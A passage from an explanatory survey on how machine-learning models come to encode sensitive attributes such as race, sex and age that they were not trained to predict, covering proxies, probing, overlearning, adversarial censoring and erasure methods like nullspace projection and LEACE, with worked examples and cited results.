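# Why it is a safety problem when an AI model can infer sensitive attributes it was not built to predict

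## Background: how an attribute that nobody asked for can enter a decision

Machine-learning models often learn to recognise things about people that their developers never asked them to predict. A network that finds disease in scans may also pick up the patient's sex, and a model that ranks job applicants may pick up their age from the wording of a CV. Sometimes this extra information has no effect, but it can also change the model's decisions, or someone may extract it for another use. Researchers in fairness, privacy and AI safety have all studied this, but they do not always mean the same thing when they write that a model "knows" someone's race, so a few terms need defining first.

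Suppose a bank trains a neural network on its old loan files to predict whether a loan officer would have approved a new applicant. The officer's decision is the *target*, what the developers train the model to predict. The applicant's ethnicity is a *sensitive attribute*, a personal characteristic whose use in the decision may be unlawful, unfair or invasive. Sex, age, health and political opinion are others. The bank wants to be fair, so it deletes ethnicity from the files before training.

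The network first passes each application through a series of layers that turn it into a list of numbers, perhaps a few hundred. A final layer then multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score. The list is called the *representation*, or embedding. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that these numbers have no readable meaning, so nobody can simply look up whether one of them stands for race.

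An auditor can test for this with a *probe*, a small separate classifier trained to predict ethnicity from the model's representations of applicants whose ethnicity is on record. If the probe does better than chance on new applicants, the representation *encodes* ethnicity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, recommends simple probes, because a complex enough one can find patterns in noise. It also recommends training the same probe on randomly assigned labels as a control. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) uses the same above-chance definition and notes that the result depends on the test data as well as the model. A result for one bank's customers may therefore not hold for another's.

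### Why leaving the attribute out does not keep it out

Deleting ethnicity from the bank's file probably achieves little, because other entries carry the same information. A *proxy* is an input, or a combination of inputs, that carries information about a sensitive attribute that was left out. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a first name on a CV, which points to gender, and a browsing history, which can reveal a sensitive attribute even if no single page does. Researchers use the term "fairness through unawareness" for the policy of removing the attribute and hoping that this makes decisions fair.

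Proxies also work in free text. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) describes loan profiles, written for language models, that gave the applicant's university instead of mentioning race. The university activated the same layers in the model as an explicit mention of race did. In advertising, auditors found that Facebook's audiences were skewed even where it had built them without protected fields. In *Big Data and Discrimination*, Gillis and Spiess (2019) ran a simulation based on Boston mortgage applications and concluded that restricting a pricing model's inputs may do little to reduce disparities between groups and can even widen them.

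How much of an old disparity returns through a proxy depends on how well the proxy predicts group membership. A short calculation gives the exact relation.

In this example, a bank's applicants belong to two groups, A and B, which are equally large and equally qualified. The bank approved 60% of group A and 40% of group B in the past, so qualifications explain none of the 20-point difference. A model trained on these decisions has only one input, the side of town where the applicant lives. This input reveals the group with accuracy *a*: a share *a* of group A lives in the north, and the same share of group B lives in the south. Within each group, the past decisions were unrelated to the side of town. The model learns the past approval rate for each side and uses it as the score for every applicant who lives there.

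Because the groups are the same size, a share *a* of northerners belongs to A and the rest to B. In the south it is the other way round. The two scores, in per cent, are:

- north: 60*a* + 40(1 − *a*) = 40 + 20*a*
- south: 40*a* + 60(1 − *a*) = 60 − 20*a*

They differ by 20(2*a* − 1) points. Not everyone in group A gets the northern score, however. A share *a* does and a share 1 − *a* gets the southern one, while group B has the opposite mix. The difference between the group averages is therefore the difference between the two scores multiplied by (2*a* − 1) once more:

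average score of A − average score of B = 20 × (2*a* − 1)² points

At *a* = 0.95 the scores are 59% and 41%, the group averages are 58.1% and 41.9%, and the gap is 16.2 points. At *a* = 0.5 the side of town carries no information, so the gap is zero.

| Accuracy *a* | Northern score | Southern score | Gap in average scores | Gap in approvals if the bank approves only scores above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
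| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 0.60 | 52% | 48% | 0.8 points | 20 points |
| 0.75 | 55% | 45% | 5 points | 50 points |
| 0.95 | 59% | 41% | 16.2 points | 90 points |
| 1.00 | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 100 points |

The factor (2*a* − 1) appears twice because the imperfect input blurs the groups twice, first when the model learns from the old decisions and again when it scores new applicants. The model therefore passes on very little of the old disparity when the proxy is weak and nearly all of it when the proxy is strong. As inference improves, the model can reproduce more of that disparity, even though nobody has changed the training goal or added the missing field.

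The last column shows how average scores can mislead. With a hard cutoff at 50%, the bank approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south, and the approval gap can far exceed the 20 points of the original bias. At *a* = 0.5, the model averages the past treatment of group B over everybody rather than correcting it.

Real data are messier, since inputs such as income are related to both creditworthiness and ethnicity, but the mechanism still works. In *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, Tenev (2024) took about two million US mortgage applications from 2018 and randomly changed approvals to denials for Hispanic and Latino applicants, until their denial rate had roughly doubled from 9.5% to 19.3%. A standard machine-learning model was then trained on the altered decisions using credit score, debt, income, property details, state and county, but not ethnicity. It predicted denial for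 17.3% of Hispanic and Latino applicants and 6.4% of everyone else. Because the bias was artificial, the experiment is not evidence of how real lenders behaved, but the correlations that let the model identify the group were present in the real data. In a second run, Tenev applied the artificial denials to neighbourhoods with many Hispanic or Latino residents. For location, the model received only the county, a much larger area, yet it still predicted denial for many of the applicants affected by the neighbourhood rule.

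Ceccon and colleagues varied the strength of the proxies, measured by how well a classifier could predict the sensitive attribute from the other inputs. They scored this with AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1.0 is perfect). They then corrupted the disadvantaged group's training labels by changing favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones, and tested the models on uncorrupted data. On a census dataset where the other inputs predicted gender with an AUROC of 0.93, full corruption raised the gap between men and women in correctly predicted favourable outcomes from 8 points to 55. On two datasets where the AUROC for ethnicity was below 0.7, full corruption had no statistically significant effect on the gap. The study covered only eight pairings of dataset and attribute, and the datasets differ in other ways. But when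 Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxies one at a time from two datasets, corruption did less damage to fairness as the proxies weakened, which makes it more convincing that proxy strength caused the difference.

In one of the weak-proxy datasets, corrupting one group's labels also lowered the rate of correct favourable predictions for the other group, as in the *a* = 0.5 case. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) explains that a model can learn a separate rule for each group when the groups are easy to tell apart, but must apply the same mixture of rules to everyone when they are not. Across eleven pairings of medical imaging dataset and attribute, the AUROC for recognising the group ranged from 0.642 to 0.986, so a developer cannot know which situation applies without measuring.

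### Encoding, use and subgroup gaps

A model can encode a group attribute without using it in decisions. *Use* means that removing or changing the encoded attribute changes the output. A *subgroup gap* is a difference between groups in error rates, accuracy or favourable decisions. Encoding, use and subgroup gaps require different measurements, and much confusion comes from mistaking a measurement of one for a measurement of another.

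A model can encode an attribute without using it. Suppose a model represents each applicant with only two numbers, and its final layer adds them to get the credit score. Suppose also that the difference between the numbers tracks the applicant's sex, while their sum is alike for men and women. A probe that subtracts one number from the other will recover sex very well, but changing the difference without changing the sum would leave the score unchanged. More generally, Glocker and colleagues explain that two tasks can rely on the same features with different weights, in which case the answer to one is irrelevant to the other. They consider a successful probe necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses an attribute.

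In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense examples so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one model's representations with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same kind of model trained on equally many ordinary examples and 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. On the full, ordinary training set, starting from random vectors instead lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even so, in a separate synthetic test, models encoded properties that the researchers had added to the data as random noise.

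Showing that a model uses an attribute requires an intervention. A researcher can remove the attribute from the representation, or swap in the corresponding part of another person's representation, and see whether the output changes. Barez and colleagues caution that removal may also delete other information, which would make a drop in performance misleading. They add that an unchanged output does not prove the attribute is unused, because the model may hold the same information in a second place. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes varying how strongly the model encodes the attribute during training and checking whether the model's fairness changes as a result.

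Performance gaps between groups are a poor guide to whether a model uses group membership. Suppose a disease is usually more advanced in one group by the time patients reach a doctor. A model will catch more cases in that group because advanced disease is easier to spot, whether or not the model encodes the group. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) examined several ways in which groups can differ and found that the best possible predictor does not guarantee equal performance across groups in any of them. Equal performance does not show that a model ignores the attribute, either. A model might use sex to correct a blood test whose normal range differs between men and women, and have equal error rates as a result.

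By definition, a model cannot use an attribute that it does not encode. This is of limited help in practice, because a probe that doesn't find an attribute may just be too simple to recover it, even when the output depends on it.

### Three routes to harm

The lending example shows the most familiar route, in which the attribute shapes decisions. The model must use the attribute for this to happen, but it can do so without anyone intending to discriminate, just by imitating old decisions well.

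Someone can also extract the attribute for their own purposes, which requires only that the model encodes it. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) use "overlearning" to mean that a model learns to recognise sensitive attributes outside its training objective, and they describe two ways to exploit it. To keep a user's photo or text private, some services run the first part of a model on the user's phone and send only the resulting representation to a server. Anyone who observes that representation can train a probe on it and infer the attributes that the split was meant to hide. Someone who has the model itself can instead add a new final layer and train the model further on a small set of labelled examples, so that it predicts the sensitive attribute directly. In both cases, the model's original decisions may have been fair.

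The remaining route is a change of population. A *shortcut* is a correlation in the training data that helps a model score well but has no proper bearing on the target, and *distribution shift* is a difference between the training data and the data a model meets in deployment. Suppose the bank with *a* = 0.95 opens a branch in a second city, where side of town is unrelated to ethnicity. The model still scores northerners at 59% and southerners at 41%. The groups' average scores are now equal, so comparing them reveals no problem, but people in the south lose 18 points for no good reason. In a city with the opposite settlement pattern, the model would penalize group A. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that medical models that detect disease contain significant information about age, race and sex, which could serve as such shortcuts.

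Discrimination and loss of privacy are reason enough to care, but there is also a safety concern about control, because nobody specified the behaviour and the usual checks tend to miss it or even reward it. In the first city, with the 50% cutoff, the model's decisions match the loan officers' 59% of the time on old files held back for testing. A model that ignored the side of town could match only 50%. A developer who chooses between them on accuracy will therefore choose the model that reproduces the bias.

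Human review may not help much. Networks can recognise a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which, as Glocker and colleagues note, expert radiologists cannot do, or at least have no training to do. A reviewer of Tenev's mortgage model could see every input but still miss the bias, because the inputs look legitimate and permitted variables fully explain the predictions. Song and Shmatikov suspect that for some tasks it may be technically impossible to list what a model has learned. Probes can at least check for attributes that somebody has thought of. Barez and colleagues consider such audits a proper use of probes, but warn against judging a model's safety from the results.

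Using a sensitive attribute is not always wrong. Breast cancer is far more common in women than in men, and a risk model that ignored sex would give worse estimates for both. Glocker and colleagues cite work showing that fair predictions may sometimes require information about group membership. Tenev's unaltered mortgage data hint at why. Lenders denied Hispanic and Latino applicants more often overall, but among applicants with debt payments above 80% of income, they refused 75% of Hispanic and Latino applicants and 80% of everyone else. Tenev suggests that heavily indebted applicants from a minority may have other strengths that the data do not record, such as steadier employment, to offset their debt. A single rule fitted mostly to the majority would then be too harsh on them. US law nonetheless forbids lenders to base a decision on ethnicity, so a lender may not be free to use it even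 where it would improve a prediction.

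## Small classifiers that learned more than their task

Song and Shmatikov named overlearning in 2019, after finding it in small networks trained on simple tasks. A network trained only to tell men from women in photographs does not obviously need to distinguish races. If a probe can still predict race from the network's representations, that information is a by-product.

The study used seven datasets, each with a target for a network to predict and a sensitive attribute. On medical records, the network predicted whether a patient scored above zero on the Charlson index, an estimate of mortality. The sensitive attribute was the patient's age, which the researchers had deleted from the records. Two networks predicted gender from face images, with race as the attribute in the UTKFace dataset and the person's identity in FaceScrub. Another network sorted photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes,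 and the attribute was which of 365 kinds of scene each photograph showed. Two text networks predicted a Twitter user's age and the score of a Yelp review, with the author's identity as the attribute in both. The last network recognised people from cropped pictures of their heads, and the attribute was whether two heads came from the same photograph.

Song and Shmatikov used nearly the same test each time. They trained the network on 80% of the data, ran it on other inputs and kept only the representation from its last layer before the output. They then trained a probe with two hidden layers to predict the sensitive attribute from that representation. The probe learned from a labelled set half as large as the original training data, which is more than many real attackers would have. Using the last layer made the test harder, though, because by that point the network could already have dropped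 information the target doesn't need.

### Race from a gender classifier

The UTKFace network predicted gender with 90.38% accuracy. The probe identified race correctly from the network's representations 62.18% of the time, against 42.52% for always guessing the most common race. Gender can explain very little of this, because gender and race were barely associated in this dataset. Their Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), was only 0.035.

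The probe beat guessing by a wider margin on other datasets. It picked the right person out of 500 for 33.65% of FaceScrub images, compared with 1.42% for guessing, and the right author out of 151 for 38.46% of tweets, compared with 6.93% for guessing.

Song and Shmatikov describe the attributes as neither finer versions of the target nor correlated with it. That fits race and gender, but not every pair. A person's identity determines the gender label on their picture, and a kind of scene is normally either indoors or outdoors. By the usual formula, Cramér's V should be close to 1 in both cases, so the published values of 0.044 and 0.052 are puzzling. The overlap matters because correctly predicting the target then reveals part of the attribute. He, Li and colleagues (2026) call this imputation in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, and separate it from what the representation adds for someone who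 already knows the target. On FaceScrub, imputation is small. Knowing a two-valued target can at most double the success rate of a best guess, so a perfect gender label would raise identification from 1.42% to no more than 2.84%, and the other 30 percentage points of the gain came from the representation.

Song and Shmatikov also trained four gender classifiers on faces of a single race each, then tried to infer race from their representations of White, Black, Asian and Indian faces. Accuracy was 61.95% for the classifier trained on White faces, 61.99% for Black, 60.85% for Asian and 60.81% for Indian, almost the same as with mixed training data. Race did not vary within any of the four training sets, so a link between race and gender in the training data can't explain this. Every censoring method that Song and Shmatikov knew of needs training examples of the attribute it is meant to hide,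 so a developer with faces of only one race could not use those methods to hide race.

### Reusing a trained model for another purpose

Song and Shmatikov also tried retraining the networks to predict the sensitive attribute. They kept the convolutional layers, the early ones that detect local patterns, and replaced all the later layers with randomly initialized ones. They then trained the modified networks further on a labelled set 2% to 10% as large as the original data, which at the low end is a few hundred faces for UTKFace. They compared the results with those of a network trained from scratch on the same small set.

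Reuse helped most on FaceScrub, where it improved recognition of individuals by 7 to 15 percentage points, and on Twitter, where it improved recognition of authors by 7 to 13. On UTKFace, the gain for race ranged from 0.25 to 4.72 points. Song and Shmatikov write that reused models always did better, but in their table, training from scratch did better in three of the five comparisons on medical records, and reuse gained less than half a point in the other two. The medical network was the only one without convolutional layers, so it may have had fewer general-purpose features to pass on.

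Deleting the original training data would not prevent someone from using the model to infer sensitive attributes, because the features that make this possible are in the model itself. Song and Shmatikov see this as a problem for data protection rules that require a stated purpose for using data.

### How censoring works

Censoring means training a model so that its representations reveal as little as possible about a sensitive attribute *s*. Song and Shmatikov tested two versions. In both, an encoder *E* turns an input *x* into a representation *z*, and a classifier *C* predicts the target *y* from *z*.

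The first version is a contest. It adds an adversary *D*, a small network that tries to predict *s* from *z*, and repeats these steps:

1. The encoder turns a batch of inputs into representations.
2. Training adjusts the adversary so that it gives the true attribute a higher probability.
3. Training adjusts the encoder and classifier so that the classifier gives the true target a higher probability while the adversary gives the true attribute a lower one.

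As a formula:

min over *E*, *C* of max over *D* of the average of [γ log p(*s* | *z*) − log p(*y* | *z*)]

γ sets how much hiding the attribute counts relative to predicting the target. Suppose γ = 1, the adversary assigns a probability of 0.8 to a person's true race, and the classifier assigns 0.9 to their true gender. With natural logarithms, the bracket comes to −0.22 + 0.11 = −0.11. If the encoder changes so that these probabilities become 0.4 and 0.88, the bracket falls to −0.92 + 0.13 = −0.79. Training adjusts the encoder to lower the bracket, so it favors this second result, in which the gender prediction is slightly worse but the adversary assigns a much lower probability to the person's true race.

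Even when the adversary used in training can no longer predict an attribute, the encoder's output may still reveal it, because the encoder may only have learned to defeat that particular adversary. Song and Shmatikov therefore trained a new attacker of the same design after censoring had finished. Earlier work had used logistic regression, a weaker attacker than the adversary in training, and had reported much less leakage. The choice of probe still affects results in newer models. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), nearest-neighbour classifiers did little better than chance at recognising race for almost all models, while a small neural network could recover it.

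The second version replaces the adversary with a limit on information:

maximise I(*z*, *y*) − β I(*z*, *x*) − λ I(*z*, *s*)

Here, I denotes mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are independent. The first term rewards information about the target, the second penalises information about the input in general, and the third penalises information about the sensitive attribute. The weights β and λ set the size of the penalties.

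Nobody can easily compute I(*z*, *s*) for a neural network, but there is a way round. Because the encoder computes *z* from *x* alone, the following holds:

I(*z*, *s*) = I(*z*, *x*) − I(*z*, *x* | *s*)

The last term is the information *z* gives about the input to someone who already knows *s*. Training can therefore lower I(*z*, *s*) by reducing the total information in *z* while rewarding the part unrelated to *s*. The encoder adds random noise to *z*, and a penalty discourages representations that differ too much from the average. A decoder is then trained to reconstruct the input from *z* and *s*. Because the decoder already receives *s*, repeating that information in *z* doesn't improve the reconstruction.

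### Whether censoring has to fail

Song and Shmatikov measured how much accuracy fell on the target task as well as on inferring sensitive attributes. All figures are accuracies in per cent. Song and Shmatikov give no results for the information method on the two text datasets.

| Dataset and attribute | Target, uncensored | Target, adversary | Target, information limit | Attribute, guessing | Attribute, uncensored | Attribute, adversary | Attribute, information limit |
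|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records, age | 84.33 | 80.16 | 82.63 | 16.00 | 32.52 | 32.00 | 26.60 |
| UTKFace, race | 90.38 | 90.15 | 88.15 | 42.52 | 62.18 | 53.28 | 53.30 |
| FaceScrub, identity | 98.77 | 97.90 | 97.66 | 1.42 | 33.65 | 30.23 | 10.61 |
| Scenes, kind of scene | 91.41 | 90.84 | 89.82 | 1.37 | 31.03 | 12.56 | 2.29 |
| Twitter, author | 76.22 | 57.97 | – | 6.93 | 38.46 | 34.27 | – |
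| Yelp, author | 57.81 | 56.79 | – | 15.88 | 33.09 | 27.32 | – |
| Heads, same photograph | 77.34 | 52.02 | 29.64 | 68.50 | 87.95 | 69.96 | 82.02 |

The trade-off was very poor on the Twitter data. Accuracy at predicting age fell from 76.22% to 57.97%, losing well over half of its advantage over guessing, while accuracy at identifying the author fell only from 38.46% to 34.27%. The information method did even worse on the cropped heads, where it ruined accuracy on the target task and left the sensitive attribute mostly recoverable.

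The scene images are a clear counterexample. The information method cut recognition of the exact scene from 31.03% to 2.29%, while indoor/outdoor accuracy fell by only 1.59 points. Although 2.29% is above the 1.37% expected from guessing, someone who knew only whether a scene was indoors could reach up to 2.74%. He and colleagues warn that an attack scoring below this kind of ceiling doesn't prove that nothing else leaks, but there cannot have been much left for this attacker to find.

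Song and Shmatikov also built a stronger attack, called "de-censoring." It first trains an ordinary, uncensored network to predict the sensitive attribute. It then trains a small translator to turn each censored representation into the matching uncensored one, and infers the attribute from the translation. Against the adversarial method on FaceScrub, de-censoring raised identification from 30.23% to 40.37%. The plain attack reached only 33.65% even without censoring, so it must have been missing a good deal of identifying information. Against the information method on scenes, de-censoring raised the rate only from 2.29% to 3.10%.

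How much the scene result damages Song and Shmatikov's claim depends on which version of the claim one takes. In the abstract, they write that censoring cannot prevent overlearning "for some tasks", which the scene result doesn't contradict. When they summarize the experiments, they drop that qualification and write that censoring cannot suppress the information. The results in their own table refute this, at least for one attribute, one layer and the attackers they tried. In the conclusion, they write only that overlearning "may be intrinsic".

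Censoring only one layer can leave others exposed, and an attacker with the whole model can use any of them. When Song and Shmatikov censored only the last layer of the FaceScrub network, with γ = 0.5, a model reused from the third convolutional layer still beat training from scratch by 7.42 points. Censoring the first layer at the same strength nearly eliminated the benefit of reuse, whichever layer the attacker started from, and lowered performance on the gender task by only 1.66 points. At γ = 1, that drop grew to 45.25 points, which left gender prediction no better than guessing. On UTKFace and Yelp, raising γ even made the attribute easier to infer. Song and Shmatikov suspect this happens because the simulated adversary dominates the rest of training.

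Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, object that too few tasks, attributes and censoring methods were tested to justify the word "intrinsic". They prove a related result for tasks with uncertain labels, meaning that every label has some chance of being correct for every input. For these tasks, any representation that helps predict the target must also reveal information about some other attribute beyond what the target label gives away, and the gain for an attacker is at least as large as the gain for the task. For example, if people disagree about which faces are smiling, a useful representation has to include something like the shape of the mouth, so someone who already knows the official label still learns about the mouth.

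The theorem holds for every training method, but it doesn't specify which attribute will leak. It could be the shape of a mouth rather than race. Stadler and colleagues tested this on 13,143 face images, using 12 attributes as both targets and secrets. Censoring the attribute that leaked most reduced its leakage, but each time they found another attribute whose leakage exceeded the gain on the task. They call this a "whack-a-mole" effect. A developer may therefore be able to hide one named attribute, but can't hide everything except the target under these conditions.

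### Why networks pick up attributes they don't need

Song and Shmatikov tried to find where the unwanted information came from. They trained one network to predict gender and another to predict the sensitive attribute, then compared how the two represented the same images at each layer. The early layers were very similar, and became so soon after training started. This makes sense if both tasks begin with the same edges, textures and shapes. On FaceScrub, the later layers also resembled each other.

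They also conjecture that when data is complex, with many different kinds of example in each class, a network may need more general features to cover them all, and that those features will be useful for other tasks. To explore this, they trained gender classifiers on images of 50 or 500 people, keeping the total number of images the same. The 500-person network's representations moved further from their random starting point, which is consistent with the conjecture. However, the comparison measured only that distance and did not test whether identity or race was easier to infer from the representations.

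Another possible explanation is that some of this information was never learned. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, gave an untrained network with random weights artificial images, including large letters made of copies of a smaller letter. A simple probe on the network's last convolutional layer identified both the large and the small letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance. Training the network to recognise one of the two letters raised the probe's accuracy on that letter and lowered it on the other, though it stayed well above chance.

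On this account, an untrained network passes along much of what is visible in its input, and training removes only some of what the task doesn't need. That would explain why it made so little difference whether the gender classifiers were trained on one race or several. Song and Shmatikov compared their attacks with guessing but not with an untrained network, so we can't tell how much of the 62.18% came from training. Their reuse experiments suggest that training contributed something, since starting from the trained layers usually worked better than starting from random ones. Two of the seven datasets are weaker evidence for this, because the scene and head networks began with layers already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and their useful features may have come from there. I suspect both explanations are partly right, in proportions that vary with the data.

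### The same effect in large pretrained models

Song and Shmatikov's face networks had three convolutional layers and processed 50-by-50-pixel images. Much larger models that are trained once and reused for many purposes show the same effect, and their representations are shared more widely.

Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, studied face-recognition models trained only to tell individuals apart. They fitted a single linear map from these models' representations to those of CLIP and similar models, which match pictures with text. The fit used pairs of representations of the same image and no labels for gender, age or ethnicity. The map let them search a collection of UTKFace representations with phrases such as "a photo of a man". Average precision, which is 1 when all the matching faces come first, was between 0.72 and 0.81, against about 0.28 for a random map.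 This result is less surprising than finding race in a gender classifier, because photographs of one person usually share a gender and ethnicity, but it means an attacker does not need a labelled set for each attribute. When the map was fitted on a different face dataset, average precision was only 0.37 to 0.61.

Models trained without human labels behave similarly. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) tested five pretrained models, most of them trained without labels, in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*. They used scans from 150 people in one dataset and 69 in another. The researchers predicted recorded sex with up to 90.9% balanced accuracy in the larger dataset and 95.5% in the smaller one. In the smaller dataset, they also matched up to 99% of scans to another scan of the same person.

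*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports an attack on the running internal state that a Qwen language model builds up as it reads. The attacker saw 0.174% of that state and none of the text. Across 300 authors, the attack's age estimates were off by an average of 6.56 years, compared with 11.30 for always guessing the median. The attack also beat guessing for sex, relationship status and education.

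Censoring one representation in a large model can leave the attribute in another, as it did in the layers of the FaceScrub network. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise hospital notes while an adversary tried to predict the patient's recorded race from the representation of the last piece of the prompt. With five equally common categories, a probe's accuracy on that representation fell to 20.3%, practically chance, but it was only 23.0% after ordinary training, so there was little to remove. A linear probe still reached about 32% on the average over the whole prompt, which a hospital might store for searching. The strongest censoring roughly halved the score for summary quality and left the probe at 22.8% on the representation it targeted. Removing attributes after training also has limits, as He and colleagues still found leakage in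 all four large image models they treated that way.

All of these experiments measure encoding, and Song and Shmatikov did not test whether the gender classifiers used race. Strong encoding does not reliably signal other privacy risks. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) tested whether an attacker can more easily detect that a patient was in the training data when the patient's sex, race or age is easy to read from a chest X-ray representation. In the larger set of tests, all 72 associations were statistically equivalent to zero. The size of the classifier on top of the representation and how long it had trained mattered more.

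## Erasing gender and race from text representations

Censoring happens during training, but developers who work with text often start from a model that someone else has trained. *Erasure* removes an attribute from such a model's representations. Researchers have tested it mostly on gender and race in English text, and more than one method appeared to work until a different probe recovered the attribute.

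### Two early warnings

A year before Song and Shmatikov, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) showed why a censored model should be tested with a newly trained attacker. Elazar and Goldberg trained a small network to read tweets and predict either the sentiment, which they had inferred from emojis they then removed, or whether the tweet mentioned another user. The sensitive attributes were race, gender and age. An earlier model had estimated the race labels from location and wording, so "race" here is closer to a distinction between African-American English and Standard American English. Both values of every label were equally common, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

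Without adversarial training, an attacker could recover race from the sentiment network's representations 64.5% of the time. Elazar and Goldberg then trained the network against an adversary that tried to predict race. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, suggesting that the representations no longer revealed race. But a new attacker with the same architecture, trained on the finished representations of the same tweets, reached 56.0%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%. Sentiment accuracy dropped from 67.4% to 64.7% with adversarial training.

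Elazar and Goldberg found that attackers beat chance even on the tweets the encoder had trained on, which rules out the possibility that it had cleaned only those tweets. Rare words may be part of the explanation, since tweets that nearly every attacker classified correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which the attackers disagreed. Perhaps such words appear too seldom in training for the network to learn to hide them. Using five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn the sentiment task.

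*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) found a similar problem in word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent single words. Earlier researchers had measured a word's gender bias by its position along the line from "she" to "he". In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues removed that component from the vectors of gender-neutral words. In 2018, Zhao and colleagues trained new vectors that pushed gender into one coordinate, which users could drop.

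Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, leaving out words like "mother", and used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters still matched the words' original gender lean with 92.5% accuracy for the first method and 85.6% for the second. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the lean of 4,000 others with 88.88% and 96.53% accuracy, respectively. These figures would be lower for less biased words, but the cause applies generally. Debiasing had moved "nurse" away from "she" but left it next to "receptionist" and "caregiver", and a CV classifier could still learn from such neighbours.

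### Nullspace projection

If one hand-picked direction is too few, an algorithm can look for the others. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, which works like this for a two-valued attribute such as gender:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the representations. Its weights form a vector *w*.
2. Remove the part of every representation *x* that lies along *w*, by replacing *x* with *x* − (*w*·*x* / *w*·*w*) *w*.
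3. Train a new linear classifier on the result. The first direction is gone, so it has to find another.
4. Repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the more common gender.

For example, let *w* = (3, 4) and *x* = (2, 1). Then *w*·*x* = 10 and *w*·*w* = 25, so step 2 subtracts 0.4 × (3, 4) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The classifier's score is now 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0, and every other point also scores 0 after step 2. The "nullspace" is the set of points with a score of 0.

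On word vectors, 35 rounds of removing learned directions lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words from 100% to 49.3%. Learning the directions clearly helped, since linear accuracy was 54.4% after removing ten learned directions and 80.7% after removing ten defined by pairs such as "woman" and "man". However, a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Another nonlinear classifier, of the type Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance on the same vectors, so even a nonlinear check can miss remaining gender information.

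Each round also removes a dimension from the representation. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers on representations from BERT, a language model that turns each text into 768 numbers. Many of these rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, computed from group averages, protects against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds and changes the rest of the representation less.

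### LEACE and its guarantee

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average representation. "Better" here means a lower value of the loss that training minimises, and the result holds for every convex loss, including the standard ones.

If every group has the same average representation, no linear probe can achieve a lower average convex loss than a constant guess. A linear probe multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results, so a group's average score is the score of its average representation. A convex loss curves upwards, so spreading scores out around their average can never reduce the average loss. The probe would therefore do at least as well if it gave everyone in a group the group's average score. If the groups have the same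 average representation, everyone then gets the same score, which is a constant guess.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal with one formula:

r(*x*) = *x* − W⁺ P W (*x* − μ)

- *x* is the representation of one text, and μ is the average over all texts.
- W is a "whitening" matrix. It rescales and mixes the numbers so that they are uncorrelated and all have a variance of 1. W⁺ undoes this.
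- P keeps only the part of the whitened representation that lies in directions correlated with the attribute. With two groups there is one such direction, the difference between the two whitened averages.

The formula finds the part of *x* that is linearly related to gender, converts it back to the original scale and subtracts it. Suppose the data are already whitened, μ = (0, 0), women's biographies average (0.3, 0.4) and men's average (−0.3, −0.4). The gender direction is then (0.6, 0.8). A biography at (1, 0) has a component of 0.6 in that direction, so LEACE subtracts 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.64, −0.48). The same operation moves both group averages to (0, 0).

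LEACE changes the representations less, measured by mean squared distance, than any other linear edit of this kind that equalises the averages. The guarantee is exact only for the texts used to compute the formula. Sampling error can leave a small difference on new data, as He and colleagues point out, and this matters more when representations are long and examples few.

Erasing a concept can also show whether a model uses it, and the test is more accurate when the erasure changes little else. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random directions had no measurable effect. A cruder erasure method raised the loss to 3.24 and would have exaggerated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

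### The test on biographies

Nullspace projection and LEACE were both tested on nearly 400,000 short biographies from the web. A linear classifier predicts each person's occupation, one of 28, from BERT's representation of the text. The sensitive attribute is gender.

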